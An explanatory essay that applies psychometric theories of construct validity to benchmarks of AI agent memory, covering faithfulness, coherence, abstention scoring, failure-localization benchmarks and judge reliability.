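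Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express a test's validity, but they showed how to use correlations to set limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that requires creativity, the square is 0.36, and creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might both require something irrelevant, such as patience. A tester could do the same calculation for a coherence score that correlates with how polished the records' prose is.

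When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or someone may have run the experiment badly. Suppose a theory ties certain responses on an inkblot test to paranoia, but these responses turn out to be no more common among paranoid patients. This result alone cannot show whether the theory of paranoia or the inkblot test is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl compare the link between theory and test to a bridge that "cannot be used unless one end is placed on solider ground." Choosing which of the two to work on is a gamble that depends on how much other evidence supports each. A researcher who changes the theory to fit the results must then collect new data to test it. Meanwhile, people should not use the test to make decisions.

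### Validity as an argument and validity as a cause

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates a principle for making inferences rather than a test. Samuel Messick made this idea central in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. They held that validity is a property of what people conclude from a score and do with it, and that each step from the score to the decision needs support.

Suppose a hospital chooses a memory system for the AI assistant its nurses use because the system scored 85% on LoCoMo. The hospital is assuming that the grader marked the answers correctly, that the questions represent other questions about conversations, that a system that remembers chats will also remember nursing notes, and that the remaining errors are acceptable on a ward. The last assumption is about consequences, which Messick counted as part of validity. The same 85% might justify choosing the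 system for a recipe assistant but not for a ward.

This discipline is useful to a buyer, but it offers little help to someone who doesn't yet know what coherence is. Critics also complain that it makes validity so broad that nobody can say at what point a tester has established it. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them, so his account can be combined with Cronbach and Meehl's.

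Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. A test can be valid in this sense before anyone has good evidence that it is.

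Denny Borsboom argues against relying on correlation with the example of thunder and lightning. Readings of the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning would probably correlate perfectly, because both depend on how far away the discharge is and how strong it is, but someone who measures the thunder has not measured the lightning. Borsboom also claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences between their scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score.

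The drawback of this account is that someone has to show that the attribute exists and explain how it affects the scores. Borsboom later conceded that the theory his programme needs is "often unattainable in psychology".

### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares the three accounts as guides to testing language models and argues that the causal account is too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. Researchers have found parts of models tied to narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but nothing convincing for an ability as broad as reasoning. Messick and Kane's account avoids this difficulty, but in Freiesleben's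 view it leaves the construct undertheorized. A nomological network gives the construct a meaning without requiring researchers to find it inside the model.

Freiesleben sets out four steps, with reasoning as the example.

1. Researchers draw the network before they write any test. They list the narrow tasks that make up the ability, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and give each a weight. They also state how the ability should relate to others. Reasoning should go with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence.
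2. They build a benchmark for each task. The questions should represent the task and should not have appeared in the models' training data. Two benchmarks that different teams build for the same task should agree. If someone will use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, it should predict how well the model fills them in.
3. They combine the task scores into a score for the ability, calculate it for every model on a leaderboard, and check whether the scores correlate as the network implies.
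4. Where theory and data conflict, they revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark builders are only gradually adopting rigorous methods of validation.

These checks are also easier to run on models than on people. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to take many tests, but running another benchmark on the same models is comparatively simple.

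Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. If no such structure exists, agreement still partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

That reply is a large concession, because a bad test can also meet a necessary condition. In a set of twenty memory systems, for example, the newer ones might run on stronger language models, which both keep better notes and write smoother answers. A judge that rewards smooth writing would then produce scores that correlate well with faithful recall across the twenty systems, without responding to faithful recall at all. Borsboom seems right about cases like this.

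A network can rest on experiments as well as correlations. Cronbach and Meehl count experiments among the evidence for a test, and they say that retesting people after a deliberate intervention is more powerful than retesting them after a period of ordinary life. They cite Porteus, who found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was therefore a better measure of planning.

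A tester of agent memory can intervene far more freely than Porteus could. She can copy a store, change only "lives in Oslo" to "lives in Bergen", and see whether the score changes. If it does, she has the kind of evidence Borsboom asks for. This also weakens Freiesleben's case against the causal account where memory is concerned. Reasoning may be hard to locate in a model, but the store is a separate component that people can often open, and any false or conflicting records in it plainly exist. Coherence in the sense of an intelligible history is harder to locate in the store, since it may depend partly on who is reading.

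For agent memory, it makes sense to define each quality by its relations to other qualities and to test those relations by intervention wherever possible.

### Statistics without a theory

Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron, philosophers who write about well-being, think that Cronbach and Meehl's method is sound but that researchers often apply it badly. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), they call the usual practice "theory avoidant" because researchers run careful statistics on a questionnaire but give little thought to what it ought to measure.

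As a result, almost any pattern of correlations can pass as support for a measure. In research on well-being, nearly everything seems to correlate with nearly everything else. Surveys that ask people to judge their lives track income more closely, while surveys of mood track things such as having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Both patterns look plausible, so both kinds of survey can pass as valid. Statistics alone cannot settle which measures well-being better, because that depends on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, a good measure might be expected to correlate only weakly with income.

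The other result is that a test can end up measuring the wrong thing. The 20 items in the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular questionnaire on mood, come from a long list of English mood words. The list was shortened with factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. This kept "alert" and "attentive" but dropped joy, sadness and anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron doubt that anyone who began by asking which feelings matter to a good life would have made that choice.

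Benchmark builders could easily make the same mistake. If they keep the questions that best separate one memory system from another, they may drop those that every system passes or every system fails. They could lose a question about a serious drug allergy this way, and the benchmark might end up full of questions about less important things, such as restaurants.

Alexandrova and Haybron recommend that researchers say why the construct matters and judge a measure partly by whether it respects that reason. A network with vague links is still open to their criticism. "Coherence goes with better performance" would be true of almost any score, since better systems tend to be better at everything. The expected size of a relation can also matter. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question whose results correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because a measure of intelligence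 should not track age that closely. Useful links are specific enough that someone can say beforehand which result would count against them.

### A small network for agent memory

The following network has four links, and its terms need fixed definitions. Here faithfulness means that the agent's answers match the transcript, which matters because users act on those answers. Coherence means that no records contradict each other. If they do, an answer depends on which record the search happens to return. Inspectability means that a person can quickly and correctly trace an answer to the records behind it, which matters because nobody can correct a bad record without finding it.

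| Link | What the tester changes | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write errors predict wrong answers | Plants more and more errors in copies of a store | The score for faithfulness falls steadily | The score stays level |
| Bounded stores lose old facts as the horizon grows | Adds sessions after the facts in question | Answers about early sessions get worse, and do so faster than with an unlimited store | Answers hold up, or get worse equally fast with both stores |
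| A store fed consistent falsehoods stays coherent but becomes unfaithful | Puts the same falsehood in every record that mentions a fact | Coherence holds and faithfulness falls | Both fall, or faithfulness holds |
| Inspectability can vary while recall stays fixed | Shows or hides the origin of each record in the view that people use | People trace answers more or less easily, and the agent's answers stay the same | The agent's answers change, or people trace them equally well |

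The first link, between write errors and the score, can be expressed as a formula. If the write stage loses or distorts a share *w* of the facts, and the agent answers correctly with probability *a* when the record is good and *g* when it is bad or missing, the expected score is (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *g*. With *a* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.1, raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.66. If *a* and *g* are equal, write errors make no difference to the score, which would mean that the answers do not depend on the records. The agent might be rereading the transcript, or the questions might be easy to guess. The formula assumes that errors in some records do not affect answers about others, but in a real store they might.

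Part of the link about bounded stores must be true, so testing it would reveal nothing about a system. A store with room for 1,000 records of one fact each has to lose at least half of 2,000 facts and nine-tenths of 10,000. The claim that the *old* facts are lost could be false, since a system might keep the user's allergy from the first week and discard last week's small talk. Testing the link also requires a comparison with an unlimited store, because a longer history makes records harder to find even when none are discarded.

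A falsehood can make the store unfaithful to its source only if it enters at the write stage or later. If the user herself falsely says in every session that she lives in Bergen, the store stays faithful when it records that.

To test the inspectability link, the tester should hide provenance, the record of where each item came from and who asserted it, only in the view that people see. If she deletes it from the records, the agent may also lose the dates that show which address is current, and its answers may get worse. The link might fail for a system whose store people can inspect only by asking the agent.

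### One failed prediction

Suppose a tester tests the link about falsehoods on the memory store for the woman who moved to Oslo. The tester replaces "Oslo" with "Bergen" in every record and runs a coherence test, in which an LLM judge looks for contradictions and gives a score out of 100. The network implies that the score should stay at about 90, but it falls to 70.

She checks the experiment first, because that takes the least work. Her find-and-replace missed a note about a flat in Frogner, a district of Oslo, and another with an Oslo postcode, so the store held real contradictions instead of a consistent falsehood. She corrects both notes and runs the test again, and the mark rises to 76.

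Next she checks the test and finds that her software has been giving the judge the transcripts along with the store. The judge has been marking the store down for disagreeing with what the user said, so the coherence test has partly been measuring faithfulness. When she gives the judge only the store, the mark rises to 83.

The rest of the drop comes from a pair of records. According to one, the user lives in Bergen, and according to the other, she walks to work at the Munch Museum. These conflict only because the museum is in Oslo, which neither record mentions. The judge took this into account, but the definition of coherence did not specify whether outside knowledge should count.

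The tester could keep the network unchanged by telling the judge to ignore general knowledge, which would again put the fault in the test. But most people would find something wrong with a memory store in which a woman walks to work across Norway. If the tester agrees, she has to change the network, because coherence and faithfulness are less independent than it implied. Truths tend to fit together, so a falsehood about where someone lives needs further falsehoods to support it. The revised link might be that a store stays coherent only if the planted falsehood has little bearing on its other memories.

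That revision changes what "coherence" means, and the mark of 83 cannot confirm it because the tester wrote the new link to explain that mark. To test it, she needs new stores and a new prediction, for example that a false birthday will not change the mark but a false home city will lower it. The experiment, the test and the theory were all partly at fault. If she had followed Freiesleben's advice and suspected only the benchmark, she would have missed the flaw in the theory.

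### Borrowing a network from human psychology

Researchers can start from the detailed network that psychologists already have for human abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis of ability tests, arranges abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. The general factor accounts for why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

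*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) uses this theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten abilities ten points each. One of these abilities is long-term memory storage, which means acquiring and keeping new information from recent experience. Four of its points are for associative memory, which includes learning a user's preferences and applying them unprompted. Another three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, for example to summarize the ending of yesterday's novel draft, and the last three are for repeating things exactly, such as a grocery list.

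GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points in all, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero on every part of memory storage, which would be hard to defend today for assistants that keep preferences and notes between sessions. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results for only these two models on the project's website.

Anyone designing a new score would first have to decide what to test. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, writes that many models "fake persistence" with large context windows or external retrieval. On that view, a folder of notes would not count as the model's memory. But someone who wants her grocery list back has little reason to care whether the folder counts, so a test of agent memory should cover the whole system, including the folder.

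Reynolds also objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still get nine points from these two abilities, although a system that can't retain anything is arguably not generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that penalize imbalance. ("Coherence" there means balance among abilities, not consistency among records.) GPT-5's four scores for working memory were 100, 0, 25 and 50, which have an ordinary average of 43.8. The paper gives their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, as 1.9, so a single failure brings the combined score close to zero.

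Choosing between these averages means taking a position on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Borsboom would probably say that neither average measures anything. He treats totals such as socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and neighbourhood, as indexes people construct for convenience. The same objection would apply to a "memory quality" score that averaged faithfulness, coherence and inspectability.

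Freiesleben defends starting from the human theory because people will read words like "reasoning" and "memory" in their human sense anyway, and a shared network keeps the technical meaning close to the ordinary one. He expects the network for models may eventually diverge from the human one. For memory, the two already differ in places. In *A Definition of AGI*, retrieval means abilities such as quickly listing uses for a pencil and not inventing facts about Napoleon, which a model does from its weights. An agent that searches its files and finds the Oslo record would score points for storage, though engineers call that step retrieval.

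The relations between qualities in human memory theory apply to agents less well than the names of those qualities do. In people, memory and reasoning are correlated, presumably because of how human minds work. In agents, a developer can attach the same memory system to a weak model or a strong one, so a correlation between memory and reasoning across products may reflect little more than which companies can afford to build both well. Psychologists' tasks still seem worth borrowing, especially those that distinguish remembering the gist from remembering the exact words, since a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Human theory offers no tasks or relations for inspectability, because nobody can open another person's memory and read the records.

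## Measuring faithful recall

Faithfulness, in the small network above, means that an agent's answers match the transcript. But a transcript offers more than one thing to match. Suppose the woman who said in March that she was moving to Oslo in June writes in May that the move has slipped to October. In July her brother emails her, "So you're staying in Lyon for good." In August a tester could ask the agent three questions:

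- What did she say in March about moving? (That she would move to Oslo in June.)
- Where does she live now? (Lyon.)
- Who said she was staying for good? (Her brother.)

A system that overwrites old records may retrieve where she lives but not what she said in March, while one that stores every sentence as a bare fact may tell her that she has decided to stay, which she never said. Combining the results for all three questions into one percentage hides which kind of mistake the system makes.

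"True now" must mean whatever the latest evidence in the transcript supports. Outdated records can also contradict newer ones, which is a problem of coherence. Attribution also needs care. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which presents a memory design for group conversations, distinguishes the person who provides information from the person it concerns. The brother provided the claim about Lyon, but it concerns his sister.

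Attribution can fail even when the store contains the right names. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of group chats, describes a case in which the answer a user needed depended on that user's own earlier request. The search instead returned three near-identical posts by a more talkative colleague, because it ranked records by topic and ignored the author named in each. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) reports an experiment that put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, where some speakers from different conversations shared a first name. For questions about these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from someone else's conversation. The agent might still have answered correctly, so this figure measures exposure to misplaced facts, not wrong answers.

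### How much a witness remembers and how far to trust her

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have long dealt with people who remember little but report it correctly. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) separates quantity, the share of what happened that a witness recalls, from accuracy, the share of what she reports that is true. It gives the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. Her quantity is 60% because she left out two people, but her accuracy is 100% because everyone she named was there. If she also names someone who was absent, her quantity stays at 60% and her accuracy falls to 75%.

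The two measures go with different pictures of memory, which *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) calls the storehouse and correspondence metaphors. In the storehouse picture, a good memory has lost few items. A subject in a typical experiment in this tradition who remembers HAT and forgets GUN gets the same score as one who does the reverse, and the experimenter usually ignores any words the subject wrongly adds. The correspondence metaphor treats memory as a description of the past, which is good if it is true to what happened. "Faithful" refers to this second kind of quality, but most memory leaderboards show the percentage of questions a system gets right, which measures quantity.

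A tester can tell quantity from accuracy only if the subject may decline to answer. If the subject has to answer every question, the share of questions answered correctly equals the share of answers that are correct. Koriat and Goldsmith showed in earlier experiments how much the option to decline affects accuracy. Courtroom researchers trusted free narrative over direct questioning, while laboratory researchers kept finding that people did better when they could pick the right item from a set. The laboratory subjects had to answer everything, unlike the people giving free narratives. When Koriat and Goldsmith gave both groups the same freedom to skip questions, the difference in accuracy practically disappeared.

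That freedom raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and lowered quantity by only 3. The experimenters then told some subjects that a single wrong answer would cost them all their winnings. Accuracy rose by another 15 points, and a quarter of these subjects made no mistakes, but quantity fell by 13 points.

Koriat and Goldsmith explain the pattern with a model in which a person finds her best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if the estimate passes a threshold *t*. Suppose that her estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the answers she rates at 0.7 are right. Then accuracy is (1 + *t*)/2 and quantity is (1 − *t*²)/2. Raising *t* from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% and reduces quantity from 50% to 37.5%. Raising it further to 0.9 increases accuracy to 95% but reduces quantity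 to 9.5%.

Withholding answers improves accuracy only if the witness can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. A witness who gives every answer a 0.5 chance of being right, and gets half of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help her choose which answers to withhold. If her estimates vary but are unrelated to whether her answers are right, withholding answers lowers quantity without changing accuracy.

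An agent's threshold for answering depends partly on the prompt. If one tester writes "answer only if you are sure" and another writes "always give your best guess", they could get different accuracy figures from the same memory store. So a tester who publishes an accuracy score should publish the instruction with it.

### Scoring 100 facts

Suppose a tester asks one question about each of *N* facts, all of them in the transcript. The system gets *R* right and *W* wrong and declines to answer *D*, so *N* = *R* + *W* + *D*. Then:

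- recall, which is Koriat and Goldsmith's quantity, is *R*/*N*;
- the accuracy of the answers given is *R*/(*R* + *W*);
- the abstention rate is *D*/*N*.

To combine these into one number, the tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. A simple rule gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and minus *c* points for a wrong answer, which makes the score *R* − *cW*. The table compares two imaginary systems on 100 facts.

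| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Recall | Accuracy | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 2 | Score at *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 81 | 9 | 10 | 81% | 90% | 72 | 63 | 54 |
| System B | 68 | 2 | 30 | 68% | 97% | 66 | 64 | 62 |

A leads on quantity and B on accuracy. B scores higher than A when 68 − 2*c* is greater than 81 − 9*c*, or when *c* is greater than 13/7 (about 1.9).

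That number is easier to understand as a probability. A answered 20 more questions than B and got 13 more right and 7 more wrong, so the extra answers were right 65% of the time. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is exactly 65% at *c* = 13/7. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow such rules, uses the same relation in reverse, so a tester who wants answers only above 75% confidence should set the penalty at 3 points. A user who wants a restaurant tip would probably accept an answer that is 65% likely to be right, but a nurse who asks about a drug allergy would not, and should choose B.

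It therefore seems best to publish the three counts and let readers choose their own *c*. The exact value of *c* at which the ranking flips is also unreliable, because it depends on very few errors. If B had got two more questions wrong instead of declining them, that value would be 2.6 instead of 1.9.

All 100 facts in this example are in the transcript, so every refusal is a missed chance to answer correctly. To find out whether a system declines when it *should*, a tester also needs questions that the transcript doesn't answer. But a system that stored nothing and declined everything would score perfectly on these. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that include images, shows something close to this. Its questions about missing information included misleading options meant to tempt the system into an unsupported answer. Systems running on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, correctly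 refused 38.1% of the time when the relevant facts were explicit in the history, and 80.2% of the time when the history only hinted at them. The rate was higher because the systems failed to find the hints and so had nothing to misuse, not because they judged better what they knew. A score for correct refusals therefore means little without a score for recall on answerable questions.

Declining to answer can also be too weak a response. If a user who has never mentioned a flat in Bergen asks, "When did I sell my flat in Bergen?", "I don't know" is safe but leaves the false assumption uncorrected. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of memory systems on such questions and found that systems that refused safely did not necessarily correct the false premise, so the two responses need separate scores.

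### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer doesn't show where a memory system lost the fact. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for locating the failure. It divides the system's work into summarization, which compresses a conversation; storage, which merges the result into the existing records; and retrieval. The first two make up the write stage. The test material is meant to make one operation fail at a time.

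- To test summarization, they describe a character named Sylas who "draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". The question is whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that shortened the note to "draws elaborate maps" will say yes. A harder version spreads the rule over three sentences that are not next to each other.
- To test storage and retrieval together, a user mentions in separate conversations that she likes fedoras, beanies and bucket hats, then asks which hats to pack. A system that treats each new preference as a correction of the last will have only one hat left.
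- To test whether a system keeps people apart, an essay says that Yuki Tanaka can't eat shellfish, and the question is whether Noah Brooks eats it. The right response is that there is no information about him.
- To test retrieval, the user states a chain of habits one at a time. Espresso leads to a call to her mother, the call to planning a day trip, the trip to packing snacks, and the snacks to taking photographs. The question mentions only the espresso and asks what she ends up doing.

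An LLM judge then receives the whole store and the records the system retrieved. It checks first whether any trace of the fact is in the store, then whether the trace still has the important details, then whether the system retrieved it, and finally whether the agent used it correctly. The first failed check determines the type of error. In one case, a man named Thorne in the original text builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher. The store contained the automatons and a motivation chart but not the number. When asked about a day when his motivation was 5, the agent said he might tinker a little. Garg and colleagues class this as a summarization failure because no later step could have recovered the number.

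When a question depends on one record, the success rate is the product of the pass rates for these checks. If a fact leaves a trace 95% of the time, a trace keeps its details 90% of the time, the system retrieves a good record 80% of the time, and the agent uses it properly 98% of the time, the agent succeeds on about 67% of questions. Each of the last three rates covers only cases that passed the earlier checks, so the judge measures retrieval only on facts that survived the write stage, and these may be the easy ones. If a developer fixes the summarizer, the retrieval rate could well fall, because harder facts would now reach that stage.

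Garg and colleagues tested four open-source systems, and none was best at everything. StructMem, which stores a graph, did well on chains of habits and very badly on the hats, while Mem0, which stores short separate facts, did the opposite. Giving the systems a stronger internal model mostly didn't help. A fifth system stored every conversation word for word and searched the results, so it could not make storage or summarization errors. It did well on conditions like the one about Sylas. But even with an exact transcript, it was weak on the hats and the chains because nothing in its store connected the scattered facts.

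Naming a test after the step it targets can be misleading, because systems may fail it for another reason. Garg and colleagues wrote the essays about people like Yuki Tanaka to expose failures of storage, but a check of the records showed that most systems failed because they compressed the long essays too much. Only Mem0 mostly failed to store the details in the first place.

That check depends on a language model, gpt-5-mini, which also answered the questions. On 100 examples that people graded by hand, it named the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time. Every disagreement was between storage and summarization or between summarization and retrieval, so the borders between categories are the least certain part of the diagnosis. When a system writes nothing, an outside observer can't tell whether it dropped the fact while summarizing or storing, and the benchmark counts this as a storage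 error by convention.

Another way to locate a failure is to replace part of the system with a perfect version. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users, tested 20 language models twice. When given the correct memories, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, the open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the proprietary ones 57.4%. Most of the failures therefore arise before the agent starts to answer, though this comparison can't separate failures in writing memories from failures in retrieving them.

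Long and colleagues seem to contradict this. When the systems they tested failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing, and they conclude that agents mainly fail to use what they can retrieve. Garg and colleagues found such reasoning errors rare on most of their tasks. The results may differ partly because the two benchmarks test different things. Long and colleagues ask how a fact has changed over time and include questions with false premises, which take more thought than a list of hats. They also count evidence as available if the system could have retrieved it, but a retrievable record may be incomplete. Until someone runs both methods on the same answers, neither result supports a general claim about where memory fails.

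Losing detail is more serious in professional work. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings. The building model contains walls and quantities, but the agent also needs information that came up only in earlier chats, such as a cost assumption or a client's decision. The best memory system answered 32.4% of 143 questions correctly. Systems often retrieved records on the right topic that lacked a unit, a qualification or the name of the building part they referred to. A judge that checked only relevance would have passed many of these records, so the benchmark scores relevance and coverage of the key facts separately.

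Testing only whether an agent completes its current task can miss failures at the write stage. In the *MemAudit* (2026) experiments, some agents finished the task and satisfied a simulated user but left no record from which anyone could recover what that user wanted. This failure causes problems only when a later session needs the information.

### Fixing the facts before writing the text

To check a stored record, a tester needs to know what it should contain. LoCoMo generated conversations first and extracted the answers from them afterwards, so any mistake in extraction went into the answer key. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, July 2026) sets the answers first and then generates the conversations.

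1. A program draws up a timeline of facts about a fictional user. Each fact has a start date and, where needed, an end date, a label for how quickly facts of its kind change, and a channel. The user may state it in a chat, send it in an email, or receive it in an email from someone else.
2. A language model writes the chats and emails from lists of these facts.
3. A checker confirms that every planted fact appears in the text. If one is missing, the model writes the text again.
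4. The program makes questions and answers from the timeline, never from the text.
5. A model with the whole text in front of it tries to answer every question, and Spencer removes those it gets wrong.

The result is 383 questions about 20 fictional users, six of whom have nine-week histories. Because the timeline records dates and channels, a tester can use the same material to ask what the user said, what is true on a given day and who said it.

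The final step removed five of the 220 questions that the program had generated for the shorter histories. The only evidence for their answers was an email from someone else, such as a relative, and the model would not state it as fact. The same caution would protect a user from a stranger's false claims. So a system can lose marks for being careful about who said something, and a tester has to decide whether that care matters more than giving the true answer. Spencer dropped the five questions, which keeps the answer key clean but also removes the cases in which faithfulness to the source conflicts with faithfulness to the facts.

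The corpus may contain facts that the writing model invented, because the checker looks only for planted facts that are missing. Spencer found one such invention, and also concedes that generated users are tidier than real ones.

Spencer used the timeline as a standard to audit what systems had stored before asking them any questions. The audit covered 66 stores, from three runs of each of two recording methods for 11 users. A language model marked each fact on the timeline as correct, distorted or absent in each store. The two-step method stored 84.5% of the facts correctly, compared with 74.6% for the simpler method, but used about 4.6 times as many tokens. Some errors were small but dangerous. In one, the system filed a permanent allergy in a slot meant for the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold replaced it.

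Spencer then matched facts to the questions that depended on them, which gave 1,092 observations. The agent missed 24.2% of the questions when a system had stored the fact badly and 1.6% when it had stored the fact well. The odds of a miss were 0.242/0.758 for badly stored facts and 0.016/0.984 for well-stored ones, which gives an odds ratio of 19.6. With only 11 users the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.6 to 50.3.

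This supports the link between write errors and wrong answers in the small network above. In the formula there, (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *g*, Spencer's figures give 0.984 for *a*, the chance of a right answer from a good record, and 0.758 for *g*, the chance of a right answer from a bad one. The second number is surprisingly high, since an agent that has lost or garbled a fact should not get three-quarters of the questions about it right. Perhaps the damage often affected a detail the question didn't cover, or another record contained the same fact, or the audit was too strict. Whatever the reason, a quiz would miss most of the damage that the audit found.

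The audit does not prove that bad records cause wrong answers. Some facts are hard, for example because the user stated them ambiguously, and could cause mistakes by both the writer and the answering agent. Spencer acknowledges this and proposes combining each way of writing with each kind of store at equal cost. Planting errors in copies of a store, as the network suggests, would be simpler.

The other serious limit is that the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the records and graded the answers. If it tends to misread "the week after Easter", for example, it would mark a correct record as distorted and a correct answer as wrong, and the two mistakes would look like evidence that bad records lead to bad answers. Spencer had a model from another company, DeepSeek, grade the answers again, but no second model or person has checked the audit. The odds ratio of 19.6 is large enough that some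 of the association is probably real, but its size is much less reliable.

### Confident errors

Spencer also looked at what the systems did when they were wrong. The most accurate memory system over the nine-week histories combined a large store that keeps sources, a short overview written by a language model, and a search for each question. The judge marked 132 of its 972 answers wrong. In 124 of these (93.9%), the agent stated something specific and false, and in the other eight it said that it didn't know. The least accurate system, a plain vector store, made 263 errors, and 62.7% of them were specific false statements.

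The better system made far fewer errors than the vector store, and it stated something false in 12.8% of all its answers, compared with 17.0% for the vector store. It also gave more right answers, so it scores higher at any penalty *c*. But 93.9% of its errors were false statements, so a user gets almost no warning when it fails. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the agent has a good memory but hardly ever withholds an answer. Withholding more answers would help only if something in its records separates the 124 false answers from the true ones, which Spencer did not test.

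The figure depends on the judge and on a crude sorting rule. With DeepSeek as judge, the share of confident errors falls to 85.4%, still the highest of the four memory systems that Spencer compared this way. DeepSeek was stricter overall and judged that each of the four systems stated something false in about 23% or 24% of its answers. By DeepSeek's marks, a penalty of between two and three points per wrong answer would erase the best system's lead over the graph store, whereas by the first judge's marks no penalty would erase it.

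The sorting rule counts a wrong answer as declining if it contains a phrase such as "don't know" or "no record", and as a confident error otherwise. It therefore counts "I don't know the street, but she lives in Bergen" as declining, although that answer contains a false claim. It counts "I can't tell from this" as a confident error. Nobody has yet compared the rule with human judgement.

Spencer released the winning design as an open-source memory library called Veracium, and so has an interest in the result. Spencer designed the system after seeing an earlier version fail on the 14 users with shorter histories, so those users were not a fully independent test. The result for the six users with nine-week histories is more convincing, because they came later and Spencer did not adjust the design for them. The library includes a check that stops an agent from asserting facts whose only source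 is another person's message. This addresses errors about who said something, but would not catch a date that the system itself recorded wrongly.

### Constraints that nobody asks about

Every measure so far begins with a question about the past, but people often mention things because they expect them to affect what happens later. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she is preparing for an important exam and wants few distractions. Much later, she asks whether to start a popular new television series. She doesn't ask what she said about the exam, and the reply "yes, it's excellent" contradicts nothing in the transcript. It is still a poor reply from an assistant that is supposed to remember her, because it ignores her wish for few distractions.

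A test made up only of direct questions can't detect this failure. Psychologists call it construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out an important part of what it is supposed to measure. A system could score 100% on LoCoMo even if its memories never affected a reply unless someone asked for them.

To fill the gap, Li and colleagues had language models write short exchanges in which a speaker reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. People kept the ones worth remembering. A model then wrote a later remark that depends on the exchange without resembling it. Li and colleagues discarded pairs that shared too many words or were too close in meaning, since an ordinary search would find those. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and inserted them into LoCoMo's long conversations, with weeks or months between the exchange and the remark. If the earlier exchange implies a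 constraint, any reply consistent with it should count as correct.

In February 2026, Mem0 scored 57.24% on LoCoMo's ordinary questions and 15.80% on the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.78% and 26.06% with the whole conversation in its context, so even a model with all the information mostly failed to apply it. Newer designs have closed much of the gap. In June, *T-Mem* (2026) reported a memory system that scored 80.26% on LoCoMo and only 5.45 points less on LoCoMo-Plus. The system stores each memory with cues for situations in which it might matter later, and most of the gain on the new questions came from those cues. In September, *JustMem* (2026) reported 62.59% for its own system on 401 of the new questions and 31.67% for the strongest rival it tested.

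These scores are hard to interpret because the judge's instructions don't match the definition of a right reply. Li and colleagues say that a reply must be consistent with the constraint, but their judge passes any reply that "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the earlier exchange. "I know your exam is coming up, but the series is wonderful, so start tonight" would pass because it mentions the exam, even though the advice violates the constraint. In another example, a man says that he has given up sugary drinks since his cousin was diagnosed with diabetes. Months later he remarks that he hardly recognizes the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. A kind reply might not mention the cousin, and the judge could fail it for that.

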